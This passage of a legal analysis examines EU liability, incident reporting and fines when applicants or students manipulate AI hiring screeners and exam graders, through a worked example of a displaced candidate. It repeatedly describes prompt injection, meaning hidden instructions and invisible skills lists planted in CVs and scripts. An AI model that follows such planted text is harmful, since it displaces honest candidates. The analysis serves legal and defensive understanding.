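Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout the systems' lifetime, including data from deployers. To check for manipulation, the provider could repeat a fixed set of paired tests every week and after every update the model's supplier announces. It should also add tests for new attacks found in confirmed cases. The number of confirmed cases alone is a poor measure of manipulation, because a sudden fall could mean that fewer people are attempting it or that they have found a method the detector misses.

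The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for graders and screeners begin.

### When a manipulated exam is a serious incident

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. The definition covers death and serious damage to health, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, none of which is likely here. It also covers infringements of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, and that part could apply to an exam.

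The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets that part as requiring reports only for infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Harm can be indirect, as when a screener rejects good candidates and the employer considers only those who remain.

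One student raising a class-test mark with a hidden instruction would not meet this standard. A university entrance exam in which 400 honest students lost their places because of 400 manipulated scripts probably would, if the grader's failure to resist also breached Article 15. The provider might reply that it had met Article 15 and that the students had found a new trick, so nobody had infringed an obligation. That argument is weaker if the grader resisted manipulation less well than its technical documentation stated, which the Commission's draft treats as a malfunction. It is weaker still if the provider knew of the trick and had not acted.

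The draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected use or errors by the system's users. This shouldn't exclude manipulation by students, because the school is the user of a grader and attempts to manipulate exams are predictable.

False accusations of manipulation could also count as a serious incident. If a guard model caused hundreds of disabled candidates to fail because their files contained accessibility text, the case would closely resemble the Commission's example of discrimination in recruitment.

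The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. It can send an incomplete report first. The limit is two days for a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states. A school or employer that deploys the system must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities, if it identifies a serious incident. If the provider can't be reached or doesn't reply within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

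The provider must tell the authorities before making any change to the grader that could affect a later investigation of the causes, even during an exam season, when it will want to fix the grader at once. It should notify them, save a copy of the faulty version with its logs, and then install the fix. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

### Who enforces the rules and what a breach costs

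National market surveillance authorities will supervise most graders and screeners. The EU's AI Office is responsible instead if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. A start-up that builds a screener on another company's model therefore answers to a national authority. The AI Office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms, such as LinkedIn. Employers and schools remain under national supervision unless they are the provider or belong to its group.

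Anyone who believes that a company or school has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through that authority. Data protection authorities separately enforce the GDPR, including its limits on automated rejection.

A provider that breaches its main duties, including those in Article 15, or a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies, so a screener company with a turnover of €40 million faces a fine of at most €1.2 million. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. Giving authorities incorrect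 or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

The list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum doesn't include the rights assessment in Article 27, monitoring under Article 72, incident reporting by providers under Article 73 or the right to an explanation. Member states must set their own penalties for these, and may use warnings or other measures instead of fines. They also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a state school could avoid a fine that a private school would have to pay for the same breach. The AI Office has broader powers over the systems it supervises. It can fine a provider under the higher maximum for breaching any applicable provision, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the provider complies.

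Most of these rules will have little effect on graders and screeners before 2 December 2027. The amendments postponed the classification rules and the duties in Articles 26 and 27, but not the chapter on monitoring, incidents and explanations, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But that chapter's duties cover only high-risk systems, so they probably can't be enforced against a grader or screener until the classification rules apply. If an older, exempt screener wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant will have to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR and anti-discrimination law.

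## Who is liable when manipulation succeeds

Suppose 400 people apply for one job and the employer's screener picks 20 for interview. Jonas hides in his CV a list of skills he doesn't have, and the screener ranks him 20th. Marta, who is better qualified, drops from 20th to 21st, and no recruiter opens her application. She could try to recover her loss from Jonas, the employer, the provider that sold the screener, or the company that supplied the language model behind it. No court in the EU appears to have decided a case like hers.

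Marta has lost a chance of getting the job, which is worth much less than the job itself. Suppose the employer repeats the ranking ten times without Jonas's hidden text, and Marta makes the top 20 in eight of the runs. If everyone interviewed is equally likely to get the job, her lost chance is:

0.8 × 1/20 = 4%

If the job would have paid her €18,000 more than her present one over three years, that chance is worth €720. A lawyer would probably charge more than that to pursue the claim.

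Causation is harder to prove when several candidates manipulate the screener. If a second manipulator also overtakes Marta, she falls to 22nd. Removing either one would still leave her 21st, so each can argue that she would have missed the shortlist anyway. Courts have ways of dealing with this, but a claim against the provider largely avoids the problem, because both manipulators exploited the same weakness in the screener.

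### Fines but no compensation

The AI Act lets authorities fine a provider or an employer, but Marta receives none of the money. She can complain to an authority and may be able to demand an explanation. The Act doesn't guarantee compensation to the people an AI system harms (*The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, 2025). *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) traces the Act's structure to European product safety law, which leaves compensation to other laws.

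The European Commission proposed one such law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert. In February 2025 the Commission said it would probably drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

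The directive might not have helped Marta much. It would have made an existing claim easier to prove, but her main difficulty is finding a law that recognises her loss. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* criticises the proposal for covering violations of fundamental rights only where national law already provided compensation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists what remains after the proposal's withdrawal: the new Product Liability Directive, national tort law and the AI Act's own requirements.

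### Suing over a breach of Article 15

Claims under national law can be hard in Germany, where the Civil Code compensates people for negligent harm to their health, property and similar rights, but usually not for purely financial losses such as a missed salary. Section 823(2) makes an exception if the defendant has broken a "protective law". To decide whether a law qualifies, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asks whether it at least partly protects individuals against harm to a specific interest, and whether a damages claim would fit the wider system of liability, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* (2025).

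EU law can also require member states to allow private claims where EU rules would otherwise be ineffective. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a trader could sue a competitor for breaking EU quality rules for fruit, partly because such lawsuits help stop breaches that are hard to detect. The court largely left liability to national law in *TÜV Rheinland* (2017), but in *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023) it required compensation for people who had bought cars with unlawful emissions devices. Bauermeister and Schwamberger (2025) write in *Private Enforcement im Digitalen Binnenmarkt* that the contrast between the last two rulings has caused uncertainty.

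In *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?*, Sierek concludes that EU law generally requires private claims where authorities cannot easily detect breaches or where a law creates duties between private parties. He includes Article 15 among the AI Act provisions that probably meet these conditions. But he adds that it can be enough to give the claim to the deployer, which has a contract with the provider.

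Sierek argues that Article 13, which requires providers to give deployers adequate information, is not a protective law. His reasons are that an employer can sue the provider for breach of contract, and that claims by outsiders such as Marta would expose the provider to financial losses it could hardly predict. Most German commentators disagree.

Sierek's argument is weaker for Article 15. Article 13 is mainly about informing the employer, whereas the resistance to manipulation that Article 15 requires matters most to the people assessed. The provider can also estimate the number of possible claimants, because each manipulator who gets onto a shortlist of fixed length displaces one person. Employers are unlikely to enforce the duty, since one weaker candidate among 20 does them little harm and they may never notice. A German court could therefore reasonably treat Article 15 as a protective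 law, though it might still refuse to extend liability for negligence to a lost job opportunity.

Marta would also have to prove that the breach made the difference. Article 15 doesn't require a perfect screener, so one successful manipulation doesn't prove a breach. Suppose an adequate screener would be fooled by 2% of hidden skills lists, and this one is fooled by 20%. If every list that fools the better screener also fools the worse one, the probability that Jonas succeeded because of the breach is:

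(20 − 2) / 20 = 90%

If only 3% of the lists fooled this screener, the probability would be (3 − 2) / 3, or about 33%. Marta would then probably lose even if the provider had broken the law. The figures she needs are in the provider's technical file, which she has no general right to see.

**France** is more favourable to claimants. Article 1240 of its Civil Code covers damage caused by any fault, including purely financial loss, and breaking a legal rule normally counts as a fault. French courts also compensate people for a lost chance in proportion to its probability. Marta might therefore recover about €720, although a court could consider a 4% chance too speculative. A German court would generally require her to prove that she would have got the job, which she cannot do with a 4% chance.

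In both countries, claims can rely on Article 15 only once it applies to screeners, on 2 December 2027. Before then, and for older screeners that remain exempt, Marta would have to show that the provider broke some other duty.

### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. It removes several obstacles Marta would face in an ordinary lawsuit, but it probably doesn't cover what she has lost.

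The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products. Read literally, neither covers a product launched on 9 December itself, presumably through a drafting error. A screener from 2025 can come under the new rules if its provider substantially modifies it, because the modified software counts as newly supplied. Replacing the language model could therefore bring an old screener under the new rules, just as it could end the screener's exemption from the AI Act.

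**Software is a product** under the directive, whether the employer installs it or uses it over the internet, and an AI provider counts as its manufacturer. The supplier of a defective component can also be liable, so Marta could in principle sue the company behind the language model. If that company released the model as free, open-source software outside any commercial activity, only the screener's provider would be liable. An employer that only uses the screener isn't liable, but a university that builds a grader for its own use can count as the manufacturer.

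A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety rules, including cybersecurity requirements, and a security weakness can make a product defective. A provider's warning to customers that hidden text may fool the screener doesn't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

Marta may still fail to prove a defect. Under Recital 30, a defect depends on a product's safety for people's health and property, not on its fitness for use. A screener that ranks the wrong person 20th works badly, but it doesn't obviously endanger anyone. Marta could argue that Article 15 of the AI Act is a safety requirement because the Act treats risks to fundamental rights as safety risks. A court would have to decide whether that broader idea of safety applies under a directive that covers physical and psychological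 injury and damage to property and data.

**Disclosure and presumptions** would help her if she passed that test. Once her evidence made the claim plausible, the court could order the provider to disclose relevant documents, such as its test results and logs. It could also require an explanation in lay terms, while protecting trade secrets. If the provider didn't comply, the court would presume the screener was defective.

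The court would also presume a defect if Marta showed that the screener broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. She could not rely on Article 15 for this before December 2027, almost a year after the directive starts to apply. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, Marta would only have to show that a defect, or its link to her damage, was likely, without explaining how the AI works. The provider could rebut each of these presumptions.

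**A third party's actions do not reduce the manufacturer's liability.** Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which is close to what Jonas did. The provider therefore can't escape liability by blaming him, and the dispute over whether an applicant is an "unauthorised third party" under Article 15 doesn't arise here. But if Marta had also manipulated her CV, the court could reduce or refuse her compensation.

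The provider could argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence might work for a new kind of attack, but not for white text, which applicants were using years before language-model screeners. The provider also remains responsible if it fails to supply necessary security updates while the product is under its control.

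### Why a lost job or grade is mostly not covered

Article 6 of the directive limits compensation to death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under Recital 24, purely financial loss, discrimination and privacy violations do not by themselves trigger liability. Marta's lost chance is a purely financial loss, so it isn't covered, and neither is a lost place at university. Jonas also hasn't corrupted Marta's data, because her CV is still intact.

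The directive therefore doesn't entitle people to compensation for harm to the careers and fundamental rights that the AI Act is meant to protect. If a defective lawnmower injured Marta, she could claim her medical bills and lost income under the directive.

Psychological injury could bring a case within the directive. A doctor must recognise and certify the damage to the person's psychological health. Under recital 21, the damage must also affect their general state of health and be such that it could require therapy or other treatment. Depression that required treatment could qualify, but disappointment does not.

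Suppose Marta becomes seriously depressed after the rejection, pays €2,000 for therapy and loses €6,000 in income while she is unable to work. She could claim the €8,000, plus compensation for her suffering if national law allowed it. But she couldn't claim the salary of the job she didn't get, because that loss results from the ranking and not from her illness.

She would also have to show that the screener caused her illness. The court can presume a causal link if the damage is typical of the defect, but depression isn't a typical result of being ranked 21st. Many rejected applicants have been rejected elsewhere too, and Marta may have learned about the manipulation only after she became ill. The strongest claim would come from a student with no earlier illness who failed a decisive exam because of a manipulated ranking and whose medical records linked the illness to that result.

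### Data protection claims

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial and non-financial damage from a breach of data protection law, so Marta could claim without a physical or psychological injury. Her main defendant would be the employer, which decides why and how to process the applications. The screener's provider usually processes them on the employer's behalf, and is liable only if it breaks the GDPR's duties for such companies or departs from the employer's instructions.

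Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and processing to be fair. Marta's score may be accurate, since Jonas changed only his own. Her best argument is that her rank of 21st is also her personal data, and that it misstates her suitability relative to the other applicants. No court appears to have decided whether the accuracy requirement covers this kind of ranking error.

Article 32 requires both the employer and the provider to ensure appropriate security, including the integrity and resilience of processing systems. It is mainly meant to protect the data from loss, alteration and unauthorised access. Jonas had permission to upload his CV and never gained access to Marta's, but he interfered with the system that assessed them both. In a December 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that organisations must prove that their security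 measures were appropriate. That rule could help Marta if a court first accepted that the manipulation was a security failure.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits fully automated decisions, may offer the strongest argument against the employer. The employer might say that recruiters made the decision. But in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons.

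According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on a finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If recruiters never open applications below 20th place, Marta can make a similar argument. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, the Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection, since the bank couldn't have explained how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The same gap exists when an employer doesn't know how its screener ranks people. But SCHUFA produced scores on its own account, so the ruling doesn't automatically make a screener's provider responsible if the provider only follows an employer's instructions.

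To get compensation under Article 22, claimants must prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them, as the law firm CMS explains in *CJEU on the GDPR*. Marta would have to show that a recruiter who properly reviewed the applications would have shortlisted her. This may be easier than proving how the model works, because she can compare her visible qualifications with the job description. But the employer holds the evidence about Jonas, and could argue that a recruiter would also have believed his false claims about his skills.

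Non-financial damage is easier to establish. In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), a bank employee had disclosed a job applicant's salary expectations to a third party. heise online's *Job application data breach* reports that the Court of Justice accepted that feelings such as worry or anger can count as damage if the applicant proves them and their cause. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, explains that there is no minimum level of seriousness, but a fear of future misuse must be well founded. Marta could claim for proven distress, but she would have to show that the breach of the law caused it, because many people are upset by a rejection even when nobody has broken the law.

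The Court also protects employers from invented claims. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), an optician accused a man of subscribing to its newsletter only so that he could request his data and then demand compensation. The Court held that claimants must prove actual damage and have no claim if their own conduct was its determining cause. Someone who applied for jobs only to provoke data protection breaches would therefore get nothing. That reasoning would not apply to Marta, because she wanted the job.

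### Discrimination and pre-contractual duties

EU discrimination law covers hiring, mainly through the Framework Directive, the Racial Equality Directive and the Gender Recast Directive, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out. Marta would usually sue the employer. Losing to an applicant who cheated isn't discrimination in itself, so she would have to show that the manipulation, or the employer's response to it, disadvantaged people with a protected characteristic such as age, sex, disability or ethnic origin.

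Such a link is possible. If tricks for fooling screeners spread mainly among young people on social media, older applicants could lose places more often. But Zhang and colleagues found only small differences between most groups of applicants, which supports such a claim only weakly. An applicant whose accessibility text triggers a filter has a more direct argument, because the employer's defence against manipulation causes the disadvantage.

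The rules on proof are more generous to Marta in a discrimination claim. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. In Germany, she could also receive up to three months' salary for non-financial harm, even if she wouldn't have got the job without the discrimination, and she wouldn't need to establish her 4% chance. She would normally have to make the claim within two months.

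German law also imposes duties on people negotiating a contract, including employers and applicants. Marta could argue that the employer had to take reasonable care in assessing her application. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that German contract law presumes fault once the claimant proves a breach, so the employer would then have to show that it wasn't careless.

Marta would have difficulty proving the breach. A private employer doesn't promise applicants a perfect ranking, and it may choose a less qualified applicant as long as it doesn't discriminate. She would have a better case if the employer had ignored a warning about Jonas's file, or had promised that a human would read every application. Even then, she might recover only the cost of applying unless she could prove that she would have been hired.

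Public employers are different because the German constitution gives applicants equal access to public office according to their aptitude and qualifications. If Marta had applied to a ministry, she could ask a court to stop it from appointing someone else until it had assessed her properly. That would usually help her more than a later claim for damages.

### When the ranking decides an exam

Suppose Jonas and Marta take an entrance exam for 500 medical school places. Jonas hides an instruction to the grader and finishes 500th, which pushes Marta to 501st. If she makes the top 500 in eight of ten grading runs without his instruction, her lost chance of a place is 80%, because admission follows directly from the ranking. In the job example it was 4%, because the employer still had to choose one person out of 20.

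Marta's first remedy would be a review of the decision. An ordinary exam appeal would not help her, because examiners would reconsider only her own answers, and her mark is correct. She has to challenge the admission list, which she can do only if she knows or suspects that someone else manipulated the exam. She can request her own script and marks under the GDPR but has no general right to Jonas's. German authorities usually allow one month for an objection, and manipulation may come to light much later.

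If the exam authority discovers the manipulation early, it can withdraw Jonas's place and offer it to Marta. German administrative law gives him little protection if he obtained the place by deception. If the authority finds out a year later, it may need to create an extra place for her, since she cannot take over the year he has already completed.

Marta could also seek damages from the state if an official negligently broke a duty owed to her. German state liability covers purely financial loss, but she would have no claim if she carelessly failed to use an available appeal. She would have to prove that proper checks would have caught the manipulation in time. If the school were private, she would probably sue it for breach of contract instead.

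### What the manipulator risks

Jonas is easier to identify than most attackers because his name is on the file. In Germany, Marta could sue him for intentionally causing harm in a way that offends accepted standards of decency, a claim that covers purely financial loss. She would have to prove that he or someone acting for him deliberately added the text, that he accepted the risk of harming other applicants, and that she lost the place because of it. He might reply that a CV-writing service added the text without telling him.

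Even if Marta wins, Jonas may not have the money to pay her. An employer or school can impose more practical sanctions. The employer can reject Jonas or, if it has already hired him, dismiss him or try to cancel the contract for deception. To cancel it, the employer has to show that the deception influenced its decision to hire him. That is easy to show if he invented a required qualification and nobody checked it. It is harder if he performed best in a technical interview, because the hidden text got him the interview but may have had little to do with the job offer.

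Depending on the school's rules, a student can fail the exam, lose a place or degree obtained through cheating, or be barred from future exams, but the sanction must be proportionate. Claiming a false skill that raises a mark might justify failing the exam, but hiding an instruction in an ungraded exercise probably wouldn't justify expulsion.

Criminal prosecution is possible but harder. Fraud in German law requires someone to deceive a person and cause a financial loss, and a separate offence covers manipulating data processing for financial gain. If Jonas gets only an interview invitation, neither offence fits easily, because an invitation isn't money or property. The case is stronger if he is hired and paid for work that requires a qualification he falsely claimed. Manipulating a grader might break exam rules without being a crime.

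### Contracts and recourse

The employer has a contract with the provider, so it can claim for losses that Marta cannot. If Jonas gets the job and performs badly, the employer might spend €30,000 on his training and replacement. To recover that money, it would have to prove that the screener failed to meet the contract and that its own interviewers wouldn't have prevented the hire. Sierek suggests that Article 13 can help define the provider's contractual duties, and the declared level of resistance to manipulation could also help.

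The provider may have limited its liability in the contract. If the limit is one year's fees and the employer pays €8,000 a year, the employer can recover at most €8,000 of its €30,000 loss. German courts strike down many such limits in standard terms, especially for gross negligence, but the employer shouldn't rely on that. It could negotiate a contract that:

- states the highest crossing rate the provider accepts for named kinds of manipulation;
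- requires the provider to reimburse claims from applicants if a known attack exceeds that rate;
- allocates the cost of reassessing applications after a failure;
- makes the employer responsible if it ignores warnings or turns off a defence.

The provider needs similar promises from its model supplier, because the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires doesn't have to divide the loss between them. A small provider may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, and could then owe an employer €30,000 and recover almost nothing from the supplier. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends that national authorities and the EU's AI Office work together on template contracts.

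If the Product Liability Directive covers the damage, Marta can demand the full amount from either the provider or the supplier of a defective model. Neither can use a contract to limit its liability to her. Whoever pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. The directive expressly lets a product's manufacturer agree with a small software supplier not to seek a contribution from it, but has no equivalent rule for large suppliers.

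The supplier has a strong defence because it isn't liable for a defect that results from the finished product's design or the provider's instructions. It can argue that it sold a general-purpose model and that the provider chose to paste invisible text into the prompt. For hidden skills, this argument will often succeed, because the provider could have removed them before they reached the model. The argument is weaker if the supplier promised that its model would ignore instructions inside marked text and the model followed them.

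Similarly, under the GDPR, an employer and a provider that are both responsible for the same damage can each be liable to Marta for the full amount, and whichever one pays can recover the other's share.

### The American case against Workday

The best-known lawsuit against the maker of a hiring screener is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in California in 2023. He alleges that Workday's software disproportionately rejected applicants because of race, age and disability. The case could decide whether rejected applicants can sue the software company as well as the employer, though it isn't about manipulation.

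Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent because the employers delegated part of their hiring to it. He doesn't claim that Workday was or would have been his employer, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. The court let his argument proceed partly to avoid a gap in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the SCHUFA case when it extended legal duties to the company that produced the score.

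In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a nationwide collective claim for age discrimination against Workday to proceed. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss most of the claims, according to GPA's *[US] Judge denies Workday's application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026). Neither decision establishes that Workday discriminated against anyone.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse permission for further class actions. It described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday also argues that its customers switch on and configure the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case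 Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

Marta would probably have no claim under the laws in this case unless the manipulation disadvantaged a protected group. But the dispute over who was actually scored shows that causation is hard to prove in the United States too. An applicant may know that an employer bought a screener but not whether the employer used it on their application.

Collective claims make small losses worth pursuing. If 1,000 people each lose a chance worth €720, their combined loss is €720,000. EU law also allows representative actions, in which an approved organisation sues on behalf of consumers, including for breaches of the AI Act. However, job applicants may not count as consumers, and those displaced would first have to learn what happened.

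American law is also moving in different directions. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the theory of disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The theory covers practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Mobley's private lawsuit relies on it and can continue. Mills reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

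### Who should bear the loss

The best argument for holding the provider liable is that it can fix a weakness once for all its customers. A provider that sells a screener to 500 employers can remove invisible text before scoring, while each employer would otherwise have to develop its own check. The provider also chooses how much to spend on testing. If it never has to compensate displaced applicants, it saves money by testing less, and the applicants bear the loss.

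Sierek warns that broad private liability can discourage companies from offering lawful products when the rules are unclear. The objection is serious because Article 15 doesn't specify how much manipulation is acceptable, but it applies mainly to new attacks and borderline cases. A provider that left white text in the prompt in 2028 could hardly claim it didn't know the risk. Limiting providers' liability to known attacks and to failures to meet their own declared limits would answer much of the objection.

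The employer also deserves part of the blame if it relied on the ranking without checking it. Reading 20 shortlisted files for ten minutes each takes a little over three hours and could expose Jonas before anyone rejects Marta. The employer sets the cutoff and decides whether anyone reviews the candidates below it. It also has the evidence needed to correct the mistake, and can easily give Marta an interview if it finds out in time. But a small company can't test a language model properly, so making it pay for every hidden weakness would be unfair.

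Jonas acted deliberately and should bear the final cost if someone can prove it. Relying on him alone would still leave most victims without compensation, since many manipulators remain undetected or cannot pay. It would also do little to deter them. If an employer catches one manipulator in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain before manipulation stops being worthwhile on average:

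0.1 × penalty > 0.9 × gain

Rejecting Jonas isn't much of a penalty if he would have been rejected anyway. Much harsher sanctions would deter more people but also do more harm to applicants whose software accidentally hid part of their CV.

Under a fair division, the provider would compensate Marta when a known attack succeeds because of inadequate defences, and could then recover the money from Jonas. The employer would pay if it ignored a warning or failed to carry out checks it had promised, and the model supplier would contribute if its model didn't perform as promised. Current law can divide the loss roughly this way once someone owes Marta compensation, but in most of the EU she will find it harder to establish that anyone does.

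The table lists the main claims. Marta is the displaced applicant or student, and Jonas is the manipulator.

| Claimant | Defendant | Legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Provider | German tort law, with Article 15 as a protective law | Courts may not extend it to financial loss; she must prove that she would have got the job |
| Marta | Provider | French tort law, for a lost chance | The chance may be too small or speculative |
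| Marta | Provider or model supplier | Product Liability Directive | A lost job or grade isn't covered; a psychological injury is hard to link to the defect |
| Marta | Employer, sometimes the provider | GDPR Article 82 | Proving that a breach caused her loss or distress |
| Marta | Employer | Discrimination law | Linking the lost place to a protected characteristic |
| Marta | Employer | Pre-contractual duties | A private employer need not choose the best applicant |
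| Marta, as a student | Exam authority | Review of the decision, or state liability | Discovering another student's manipulation before the deadline |
| Marta | Jonas | German tort law on intentional harm | Proving intent and causation; he may be unable to pay |
| Employer | Jonas | Dismissal or cancellation of the contract | Proving deception, and for cancellation that it influenced the hiring decision |
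| Employer | Provider | Contract | Limits on liability; interviewers may also have missed the problem |
| Provider | Model supplier | Contract, or recourse after paying Marta | Supplier's terms; the defect may lie in the screener's design |
| US applicant | Screener company | Federal discrimination law, treating the company as an agent | Proving that the software scored the applicant and disadvantaged a protected group |
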